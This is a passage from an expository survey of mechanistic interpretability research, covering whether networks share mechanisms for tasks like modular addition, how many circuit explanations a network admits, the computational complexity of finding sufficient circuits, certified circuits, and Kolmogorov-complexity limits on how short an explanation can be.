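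The weak form can be enough to make a known mechanism quick to recognise. Bilal Chughtai interpreted one network by hand and then automated the analysis for the others, since a program can check which of a group's known representations appear in a network's weights. But an automated search is no better than the original account of the mechanism, and that account could be wrong. Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and concluded that they used a different algorithm, based on cosets. In modular addition, a coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder, such as 0, 3, 6 and 9 on a 12-hour clock, which all leave 0 when divided by 3.

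Even modular addition seemed to have more than one solution. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, gave the name "clock" to the algorithm that adds angles and described a rival, the "pizza", in networks with a different form of attention. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. If their angles are $A$ and $B$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\tfrac{A-B}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{A+B}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{A+B}{2}\Big).$$

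All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so the line identifies the answer. If the two inputs are almost opposite each other, their midpoint lies close to the centre, where all the lines meet, so that frequency gives little information. Zhong and colleagues reported that one network could contain both algorithms at once.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and multilayer perceptrons all use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem gives a way to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In addition modulo 66, a neuron that follows a wave with 11 cycles responds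 equally to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, so it can test for one remainder. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same wave picks out a set of numbers that behave only roughly alike, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Together, the different frequencies narrow the candidates to one answer.

They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose the score of each answer is a sum of $q$ cosine waves with randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta q$ if

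$$q > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $\rho = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this requires four frequencies at $n = 113$ and only twelve at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. In experiments, the number of frequencies that networks learned also grew roughly as the logarithm of $n$. In networks with one to four hidden layers, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep full accuracy over a wide range of training settings. They could not explain why the simplest one-layer networks learn about $n/2$ frequencies while others learn only a few. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, and they consider knowing this necessary for fully understanding the task.

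Many of the same researchers then compared the internal geometry of more than 700 networks that add modulo 59 (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). In the first layer, the supposed clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, formed the same disc of midpoints as the pizza networks. Networks that receive the two inputs side by side formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the disc is a linear projection of this torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

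Both 2025 papers defend universality by describing the networks more abstractly, but a description can be too abstract to be informative. At the most abstract level, all networks that add correctly do the same thing, so a shared description is informative only if it also predicts something about their internals. The descriptions in these papers predict the number of frequencies and the shape of the first layer's activity, so they meet this condition. But recognizing what the networks shared took a lot of work. Almost three years after Nanda and colleagues' paper, researchers were still working out whether very small networks trained on a single task used the same method.

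### Known mechanisms in unfamiliar coordinates

An analyst who describes a mechanism in the wrong coordinates may not recognise it. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use waves of every frequency, which suggested that they had a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the choice of Fourier transform. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 2 × 6 leaves a remainder of 5, and 2, 6 and 5 are the second, third and fifth powers of 3. If we label the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain and the network turns out to be adding. This is quick to check with the right labels, but finding them took new research.

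*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same waves and trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, that had learned to do modular addition with images instead of numbers. Existing methods were enough to find the familiar algorithm in this very different kind of network.

Sometimes the change of coordinates is simple. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studies models from a two-layer transformer up to Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, and concludes that networks trained from different random starting points learn the same features up to a rotation. A standard calculation finds the best rotation from two networks' activations on the same inputs. Its running time grows as the cube of the number of dimensions, so $m$ would be small. The paper predicts that, after this correction,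 tools based on individual weights will transfer less well than tools based on activations, such as sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a few features from a large dictionary).

### Comparing language models without interpreting them

The platonic representation hypothesis, a bold form of universality that Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that the representations of different networks converge towards a shared model of the world as the networks become more capable. But two networks might represent the world similarly and still compute different things with those representations, so such convergence would not by itself show that they share circuits.

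Studies of one behaviour, indirect object identification, have found that language models share circuits within families, but less between them. In this task, a model reads that John and Mary went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and must supply "Mary". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites one study that found the same circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2, and another that found a consistent circuit across Pythia models of all sizes. The Pythia circuit differed from GPT-2's and had more components in larger models.

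Sun and Toneva propose a test of whether two networks share an interpretation that does not require anyone to state the interpretation first. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare networks A and B, the test makes variants of A by changing components that have no causal role in the behaviour, so that each variant should still have A's interpretation. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn the activations of one network into those of another. If A and B work in the same way, a variant of A should be closer to A than B is only about half the time. The test repeats the comparison many times, in both directions. If the variant is closer in a fraction $q$ of the comparisons, the score is

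$$1 - |2q - 1|,$$

which is 1 when $q$ is one half and 0 when the variant is always closer.

They first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same solution scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the test also detects partial similarity.

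On indirect object identification, the average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia-2.8b and Pythia-160M came out as equivalent, so interpreting the smaller model, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters, may be enough for this task. Two of the Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, which Sun and Toneva cannot firmly explain.

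The comparison takes little work, but preparing for it may take a lot. Making the variants requires knowing which components matter for the behaviour, and for GPT-2 and Pythia this information came from earlier studies. Sun and Toneva's theorems also show that the test is less informative when interpretations are very abstract. Their upper bound on the difference between two interpretations includes a term for how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be. This term is large when very different networks can implement the same interpretation, and similar activations are then only weak evidence that two networks have similar interpretations.

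### Many explanations for one network

All this assumes that a network has a definite mechanism to recognise. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 different circuits that still computed XOR perfectly.

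They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as true, but AND if we count only 2 as true. Each choice changes what the later neurons appear to do, so the number of readings multiplies from layer to layer.

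Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network was no more conclusive. The standard test changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks that both give the same output. The network could have implemented any of 56 logic formulas for XOR. Méloux and colleagues tried only two and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed the test perfectly. Both formulas passed in at least one place.

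The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits for their part of the computation. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

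In these experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes of this ambiguity, which have different remedies. For methods that only predict outputs or concepts from data, the cause is underspecification, meaning that many models fit the same observations. Restricting the permitted explanations, for example by limiting their complexity, reduces the ambiguity. For methods that intervene on a network, the cause is overdetermination, meaning that the network may contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. More targeted interventions can help. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Several interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, so the paper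 recommends running each method on such networks as a control.

The same paper treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers a chosen set of questions about a network, and judges it by its accuracy on those questions instead of searching for one true explanation. Several explanations can then be good at once, just as a road map and a relief map can both be good maps of the same region. This fits algorithmic understanding, since an algorithm that must answer questions about a network can use any explanation that gives correct answers. If anything, having many acceptable explanations should make it easier to find one. But they must be correct on all the questions that matter, because explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on others.

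The ambiguity is a bigger problem for sharing work between networks. Two teams may describe the same mechanism so differently that nobody notices the match, as seems to have happened with the clock and the pizza. False matches are also possible. Both XOR formulas passed the standard test in the same network, so passing it is only weak evidence that a new network uses a familiar algorithm. An analyst who accepted such matches could recognize algorithms very quickly, but would still have to find out which matches are real.

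## How hard is it to find the part of a network behind a behaviour?

Méloux and colleagues found their 85 circuits for XOR by trying every combination of parts, which is feasible only in a tiny network. Fifty neurons have $2^{50}$ subsets, or about $10^{15}$, and each additional neuron doubles the number. Practical methods try a small number of subsets, and often return circuits that are larger than necessary or fail on new inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any method could do better on every network. They studied ReLU multilayer perceptrons with yes-or-no outputs. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are also relevant to the search for circuits of individual neurons in language models.

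### Sufficient, minimal and necessary circuits

A circuit is sufficient if setting all the other neurons to zero leaves the network's output unchanged. This has to hold only on known inputs for a local circuit, and on all possible inputs for a global one. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so the question is whether a small one exists.

"Small" can mean several things, which Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate with a toy network. Its two inputs are 0 or 1, and it combines the values of six components with XOR, written $\oplus$:

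$$v_1 = x_2,\qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\qquad v_6 = 0.$$

Equal values cancel each other, so the network outputs $x_2$.

A minimum circuit is a sufficient circuit with the fewest components. Here it is $v_1$ alone. A minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit that contains no smaller sufficient circuit. The pair $v_2$ and $v_4$ is minimal, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and neither component is enough alone, but it is twice as large as the minimum circuit. A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one known breaking point, a component whose removal changes the output. All six components together are quasi-minimal with $v_1$ as the breaking point, even though $v_6$ does nothing.

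A necessary circuit is a set that includes at least one component from every sufficient circuit, so removing it disables them all. The smallest necessary circuits in the toy network have three components, for example $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. Disabling every sufficient circuit therefore takes at least three removals, even though the network has a sufficient circuit of only one component.

This example also shows how local and global circuits differ. On the input (0, 1), $v_4$ alone gives the right output, but on (1, 1) it gives 0 instead of 1.

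### Which searches are hard

The main results of Adolfi and colleagues are as follows, where $k$ is a limit that the user sets.

| What the user asks for | On known inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most $k$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| A minimal sufficient circuit of at most $k$ neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
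| The number of sufficient circuits of at most $k$ neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| At most $k$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most $k$ neurons that impose one run's output on other runs when someone copies their values across | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A necessary circuit of at most $k$ neurons | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
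| At least $k$ neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Polynomial time | Open |

A forward pass is enough to check a proposed local circuit, so finding one is a problem in NP. Checking a global circuit is much harder, because its outputs must match the network's on every input. Finding one means answering the question "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, the outputs match?" Questions of this form make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Each further level adds another switch between "there is" and "for all".

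Any local search translates efficiently into a SAT problem, and SAT solvers often do well on problems that are hard in theory. The search for global sufficient circuits has no such translation unless NP equals $\Sigma_2^p$, which theorists doubt.

#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. A fast method for #P-complete problems would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy quickly. Knowing the number of small circuits in a network would tell an analyst whether a random search was likely to hit one, but getting that number is harder than finding a circuit.

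An NP-hard problem may still be manageable if the exponential part of the running time depends only on something that stays small in practice. Suppose a method could find a circuit of $k$ neurons among $n$ in about $2^k n$ steps. For 10 neurons among 1,000, this would be about a million steps, whereas there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of 10 to try. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such method exists for sufficient circuits, assuming a standard conjecture similar to P ≠ NP. This holds even if the circuit's size and the network's depth, number of inputs, number of outputs and largest weight are all limited at once.

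One query in the table does become tractable this way. Testing whether a behaviour survives removals is feasible on a known input if the set of neurons being tested is small, and on all inputs if the network also has few inputs.

The problem stays hard even if a slightly larger circuit is acceptable. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses. These two results do not rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size. For necessary circuits on a known input, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out a guarantee of any fixed multiple of the smallest size.

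### A hard search in a network with one input

The proof for local sufficient circuits uses the clique problem, which is NP-complete. Some people in a group know each other, and the question is whether there are $k$ of them who all know each other. Any such problem translates into a network with four layers:

1. A single input neuron, which is on.
2. One neuron for each person, which the input neuron switches on.
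3. One neuron for each pair of acquaintances, which is on only if the neurons for both people are on.
4. An output neuron, which answers yes if at least $k(k-1)/2$ pair neurons are on. This is the number of pairs among $k$ people.

A sufficient circuit with at most $k(k-1)/2 + k + 2$ neurons must contain the input neuron, the output neuron and at least $k(k-1)/2$ pair neurons, which leaves room for at most $k$ neurons that represent people. A set of $k$ people can form that many pairs of acquaintances only if they all know each other, so the circuit exists exactly when the clique does. For $k = 3$, the limit is eight neurons, and three people who all know each other are easy to find if they exist. But there are about $3.4 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 people from 1,000, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every group.

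The network's behaviour, however, is trivial, since a single forward pass shows that it answers yes on its one input. The difficulty comes entirely from the demand for a small circuit, whereas in the timetable network of the earlier section it came from the task that the network had learned. The proof for global circuits is similar. It uses a network that answers yes on every input by testing a long list of conditions, at least one of which always holds, and the problem is to decide whether $k$ of these conditions would be enough.

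These theorems therefore limit one kind of short explanation, a subset of the network's own parts. They do not show that the network's behaviour is hard to know. A circuit's size matters a great deal to a person who has to read it, but algorithmic understanding does not require a circuit.

### A quasi-minimal circuit in ten tests

The search is fast if the circuit doesn't have to be small. Suppose 1,024 neurons are listed in some order. Removing none of them leaves the output unchanged, and Hadad and colleagues assume that removing all of them changes it, since otherwise the empty circuit would be sufficient. The first test removes the first 512 neurons. If the output is unchanged, the next test removes the first 768, and if it has changed, the next test removes the first 256. Each test halves the gap between a number of removed neurons that leaves the output unchanged and a larger number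 that changes it.

After ten tests, the two ends of the interval differ by one neuron. For example, removing 700 neurons might preserve the output while removing 701 does not. The remaining 324 neurons are then a sufficient circuit, and the 701st neuron is its breaking point. The output may change and change back several times as more neurons are removed, but if it is preserved at the start of an interval and not at the end, there must be two neighbouring points between which it goes from preserved to not preserved. On one known input, each test is a forward pass, so the search takes about ten forward passes.

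The result depends heavily on the order. If we remove components from the toy network starting with $v_1$, the method stops after two tests and returns all six components, although $v_1$ alone would be enough. If we start with $v_6$, the method also stops after two tests, but returns $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, with $v_3$ as the breaking point. The value of $v_3$ is $x_1$, which has no effect on the network's output. Removing $v_3$ breaks the circuit only because it was cancelling $v_2$.

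A user learns that the circuit reproduces the output on the tested inputs and that removing one particular component would break it. The other components may be unnecessary, the circuit may be far larger than it needs to be, and it may fail on other inputs. Even the component that cannot be removed may have little to do with the task. Ordering the neurons by estimated importance can make small circuits more likely but does not guarantee them.

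More tests give somewhat better answers. With 1,024 components, trying to remove each in turn takes 1,024 tests, and repeating this until no single component can be removed takes at most about 525,000. Every component of the resulting circuit is a breaking point, but the circuit may not be minimal. In the circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, for example, no component can be removed alone, but $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass is enough to reach a minimal circuit if adding components to a sufficient circuit never breaks it. The toy network lacks this property, since $v_1$ is sufficient but $v_1$ with $v_2$ is not.

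### Explaining a decision by its inputs

An older line of research concerns which inputs, rather than which neurons, account for a decision. Suppose a network refuses a loan on the basis of 30 yes-or-no facts about the applicant. A sufficient reason is a set of these facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used questions of this kind to compare multilayer perceptrons with simpler models.

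For a single neuron, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find. An algorithm can calculate how far changing each fact could move the score towards approval, then fix the facts in order, largest effect first, until changing all the others together could not reverse the decision. In a multilayer perceptron, facts can interact, so this procedure fails. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient reason of a given size is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Like the search for a global circuit, this problem is in $\Sigma_2^p$, because a solution is a set of facts that works for all values of the others.

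Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) allowed exceptions by asking for a small set of facts that preserves the decision with at least a given probability when the other facts are random. This problem is complete for NP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$, a class that contains the entire polynomial hierarchy. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether most possible cases give "yes". A problem is in NP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$ if an algorithm that can call on a solver for PP could quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer.

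Tolerating exceptions makes the problem harder because one has to count how many cases go wrong, whereas a single counterexample is enough to reject a set of facts when no exceptions are allowed. Sampling can estimate this count, so part of the extra difficulty comes from insisting on an exact threshold. Even with sampling, there are still exponentially many sets to choose from.

A global sufficient reason is a set of input facts that determines the decision for every applicant. Shahaf Bassan and colleagues (2024) found that, for neural networks, a small global set is easier to find than a small local one, while Adolfi and colleagues found the opposite for sufficient circuits. The global set is easier because it can leave out only facts that never affect any decision, so there is just one minimal set. To prove that this set has more than $k$ facts, one can present $k + 1$ pairs of applicants.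 The two applicants in each pair receive different decisions and differ in only one fact, which is a different fact for each pair. The question "does the smallest global set have at most $k$ facts?" is therefore in coNP, below $\Sigma_2^p$.

### Circuits that come with a guarantee

Two methods from 2026 give different kinds of guarantees about circuits. Hadad and colleagues certify that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's on every input in a small region around a few given images, when the components outside the circuit are set to zero. This is stronger than a test on known inputs but much weaker than a guarantee for all inputs. Their method feeds the same input to the network and a copy of the circuit, and uses a verification program to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. It then removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only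 if the proof still succeeds.

Verification is itself NP-hard, so each proof can take a long time. Hadad and colleagues limited the main search in each proof to 45 seconds. They compared their method with a version of the same procedure that used only tests on the given images.

| Task | Components | Average time with tests | Average time with proofs | Tested circuits that held across the region |
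|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% |

A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in an image. The proofs took thousands of times as long as the tests, but the certified circuits were not much larger. For handwritten digits, the certified circuits averaged about 16 neurons, compared with 13 for the tested circuits.

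A second guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit. Setting them to zero is somewhat arbitrary, since they might never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certify circuits whose output on the given images stays within the tolerance when the other components take any values that some input in the region produces. This took up to 90 minutes per circuit on average.

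Combining the two guarantees can make small circuits easier to find. If a circuit works whatever values the other components take, it should still work when one of them is added to it, because this only restricts the values that component can take. A single pass of removals then gives a minimal circuit. The proof also requires that any values the components can take separately can occur together. This is a strong requirement, and it fails in the small network from the first section that outputs the larger of two numbers, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$ can each be positive but never at the same time.

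The same property, that a sufficient circuit still works when components are added, also gives a lower limit on a circuit's size. If removing some set of components from the full network breaks its behaviour, every sufficient circuit must contain at least one member of that set. If we collect many such sets, no sufficient circuit can be smaller than the smallest group of components that includes a member of each. Finding that group is NP-complete too, but existing solvers can often do it. On the network for handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues used sets of up to three neurons; there are 4,991 such sets. In some runs, the circuit from a single pass was the same size as the limit, so it was a minimum circuit.

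Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, work with much larger networks, including the image model ResNet-101 and the language model GPT-2 Small. They certify that the choice of components would stay the same if someone changed a few of the examples that define the behaviour. Their method takes any existing procedure for finding circuits and reruns it on 1,000 random selections of the examples. In the standard setting for images, each selection leaves out every example with probability 0.6. A component belongs to the certified circuit if the procedure includes it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of cases, usually 95%, with a statistical margin for the limited number of runs. If $p$ is the probability of leaving out an example, the choice is then stable under up to

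$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or replacements, with 99.9% confidence. The brackets mean rounding down. For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, this gives $r = 1$, so the standard guarantee for images covers a single changed example. Larger sets of examples support guarantees for up to 59 changes. Because the method can store and reuse most of the computation, 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one.

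Certified circuits in GPT-2 Small were smaller than those from the underlying procedure. On indirect object identification, they reached full accuracy with 13% of the connections instead of 30%. But stability does not guarantee that a circuit is faithful, because a procedure that ignored the examples and always returned the same arbitrary circuit would be perfectly stable.

When Anani and colleagues tested ResNet-101 on a collection of difficult photographs, the model was right 7% of the time and its certified circuits were right 94% of the time. A faithful circuit would have reproduced the model's mistakes, so these circuits were accurate without being faithful. Each circuit's accuracy was also measured only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would have scored 100%.

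### Do trained networks escape?

Like the theorems on verification, these results concern the worst case, which training might never produce. Adolfi and colleagues partly address this concern. Under standard assumptions, their results also rule out any fast algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient circuit in all cases except a number that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. There are therefore more than a few hard networks. But the total number of networks grows exponentially with size, so the hard ones could still be a vanishing fraction that training avoids.

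Their main argument is empirical. Circuits found in trained networks often turn out to be unfaithful on other data or to contain superfluous components, and results vary a lot between tasks and settings. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the theory would lead us to expect this. For example, a popular method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues (2023) removes components one at a time whenever doing so has little effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can have all of these defects and still look convincing on the data used to find them.

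The failures fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that trained networks are hard cases, because the same methods also fail on easy ones. The toy network has only 64 subsets of components, so trying them all would find its minimum circuit, yet the halving method may return the entire network. Similarly, in the experiments by Hadad and colleagues, most circuits that passed tests on a few images failed somewhere in the surrounding region, but the same networks contained faithful circuits of similar size, and the verification program could find them. The faster method lacked a thorough check, which took thousands of times more computation but was still feasible for networks of that size.

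These results don't show that the search stays feasible in large networks. The largest network in those experiments had 72 components, and the exact lower limits on circuit size come from a network with 31 neurons. Nobody has comparable limits for a language model, so when a method finds a large circuit in one, it is unclear whether a much smaller circuit exists.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have some structure that makes circuits easier to find. One candidate is redundancy, because a rough search is more likely to find a circuit if many different ones can produce the same behaviour. That circuit would then be only one of many competing explanations, the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues observed in their small networks.

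## How short can a complete explanation be?

A short explanation could be a small circuit, a formula, a program or a text in a language that nobody has invented yet. The difficulty of finding small circuits doesn't limit the other kinds, but a counting argument limits them all, because any language has too few short descriptions to give every network its own.

### More networks than short descriptions

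A network with $n$ weights of $q$ bits each has $2^{nq}$ possible settings. Only $2^k - 1$ strings are shorter than $k$ bits, and each can describe at most one setting, so fewer than one setting in 1,000 can have a description more than ten bits shorter than $nq$. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, that is ten bits out of 16 million. A different description language doesn't help, because a program that translates between two languages has a fixed length. No setting needs a description much longer than $nq$, since a program can print the weights.

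A description of a network's behaviour can be a little shorter than a description of its weights, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. If a hidden layer has 1,000 neurons, reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the network's behaviour. There are 1,000! possible orders, so about 8,500 bits of the weights record only the order. This is a small saving for a layer that may have a million weights.

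### A recipe instead of the weights

The counting argument applies to typical settings of the weights, which training doesn't produce. Suppose a network with a million 16-bit weights has learned to add modulo 113, and the script that trained it is 10,000 characters long, or 80,000 bits. The script generates its own examples and fixes the random seed, so anyone who runs it on hardware that rounds in the same way gets exactly the same weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is therefore at most about 80,000 bits, or 1/200 of their length.

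A complete training recipe for a language model must include the training text. Suppose a model has a billion 16-bit weights, which take up 16 billion bits, and was trained on twenty billion words. That text is about 120 billion characters long and would take up far more than 16 billion bits even after good compression. The recipe for this model is therefore shorter than its weights only for someone who already has the text.

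Even a short training recipe explains little. It describes how the weights arose, but a reader learns almost nothing about the network's behaviour without rerunning the training and analysing the result. Rerunning it gives nothing new to someone who already has the weights, and an algorithm that received the recipe as advice would save no time.

There is some direct evidence that training makes weights less random. In *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the weights of image models before and after training. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they used a substitute that splits a string into small blocks and adds little for repeated ones. More than 90% of the models had a lower value after training. In three networks that they trained themselves, the value fell by 2%, 6% and 25%. However,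 the method first reduces every weight to a single bit, so it ignores most of what the weights contain, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues warn that such substitutes can mislead.

They also trained networks to have short descriptions, by building all the weights from a limited stock of repeated blocks. In a small vision transformer, a block of four 32-bit weights normally takes 128 bits. With a stock 1% as large as the number of blocks, identifying the stock block to use takes 14 bits, and storing the stock adds about 1.3 bits per block. This made the description 8.4 times shorter, and accuracy stayed at about 83%. The same restriction cut another network's accuracy from 89% to 49%. The method picks the stock blocks at random from the network's own weights, so the shorter description is no easier to understand.

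### The complexity gap theorem

In *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025), a model is a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation is another such function $g$. Their Kolmogorov complexities are $K(f)$ and $K(g)$. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem states that if

$$K(g) < K(f) - c,$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant, then $g(x) \neq f(x)$ for at least one input $x$. The proof is short. If $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. Then $K(f)$ could be no larger than $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption.

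The theorem is correct, but it adds little to the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. It also doesn't show that an explanation much shorter than the weights must fail, because $K(f)$ measures the behaviour and not the weights. The program "add $a$ and $b$ and take the remainder after division by 113" is a few hundred bits long. It accounts perfectly for the outputs of a network that takes up 16 million bits, if the network adds without mistakes. (Explaining the internal computation takes more, such as the account of waves and circles by Nanda and colleagues.)

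The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one error, which may not matter. Suppose a network that takes 100 bits as input follows a simple rule except on 1,000 inputs scattered at random. Listing the exceptions takes more than 90,000 bits, so $K(f)$ is large. Somebody who states only the rule is wrong on 1,000 of the $2^{100}$ possible inputs and would probably never notice.

Rao also gives a lower bound on the largest error, equal to the smallest possible difference between two distinct outputs. For a yes-or-no model, this again means at least one wrong answer. If a model's outputs can be any real numbers, that difference can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the bound doesn't rule out arbitrarily small errors.

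The trade-off is much harsher for functions without any pattern. Suppose a fair coin decides the answer to each of the $2^n$ possible inputs. A complete table takes $2^n$ bits. Information theory shows that an explanation that may be wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs (up to one half) still needs about

$$\big(1 - H(\varepsilon)\big)\,2^n \text{ bits}, \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

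Allowing errors on 1% of inputs saves only 8% of the table. Allowing 10% saves 47%, and allowing 25% saves 81%.

For random functions, Rao makes the stronger claim that every explanation up to about $2^n - n$ bits long is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation could list the answers for slightly more than half the inputs and use the more common remaining answer for all the others. It would be wrong on less than a quarter of the inputs and need only slightly more than $2^n/2$ bits. Rao's proof does work for explanations up to about $0.18 \times 2^n$ bits long.

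The outputs of many networks change only gradually with their inputs, which makes approximate explanations easier. Rao divides the space of inputs into a grid and records one output per cell. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, the output changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, and errors up to 0.1 are acceptable. With two inputs, 64 cells are enough. With ten, the grid has about $10^{12}$ cells. Rao also states a lower bound on explanation length for every such function, but a constant function is a counterexample because a few bits describe it exactly. The number of inputs therefore shows how long an explanation might have to be, but the actual length depends on what the network has learned.

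### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider the task as well as the model. They argue that four conditions can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness. They call this a quadrilemma. Since nobody has precisely defined what makes an explanation interpretable, they assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short.

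Their model gives each possible answer $y$ to an input $x$ a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. An explanation $e_x$ is completely faithful on that input if a fixed program can compute all these probabilities from it to any precision. If $\ell$ is the length of $e_x$ in bits, they prove that

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c.$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ from input $x$, and $c$ is a fixed constant, which may be negative. The term $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ is the surprisal of the answer under the model, which is small when the model gives that answer a high probability.

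The proof uses the explanation to encode the answer. Anyone who has $e_x$ can compute the probability of every answer and assign shorter codewords to more likely answers. The codeword for $y$ is about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits long. The explanation and the codeword together identify $y$, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces $y$. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

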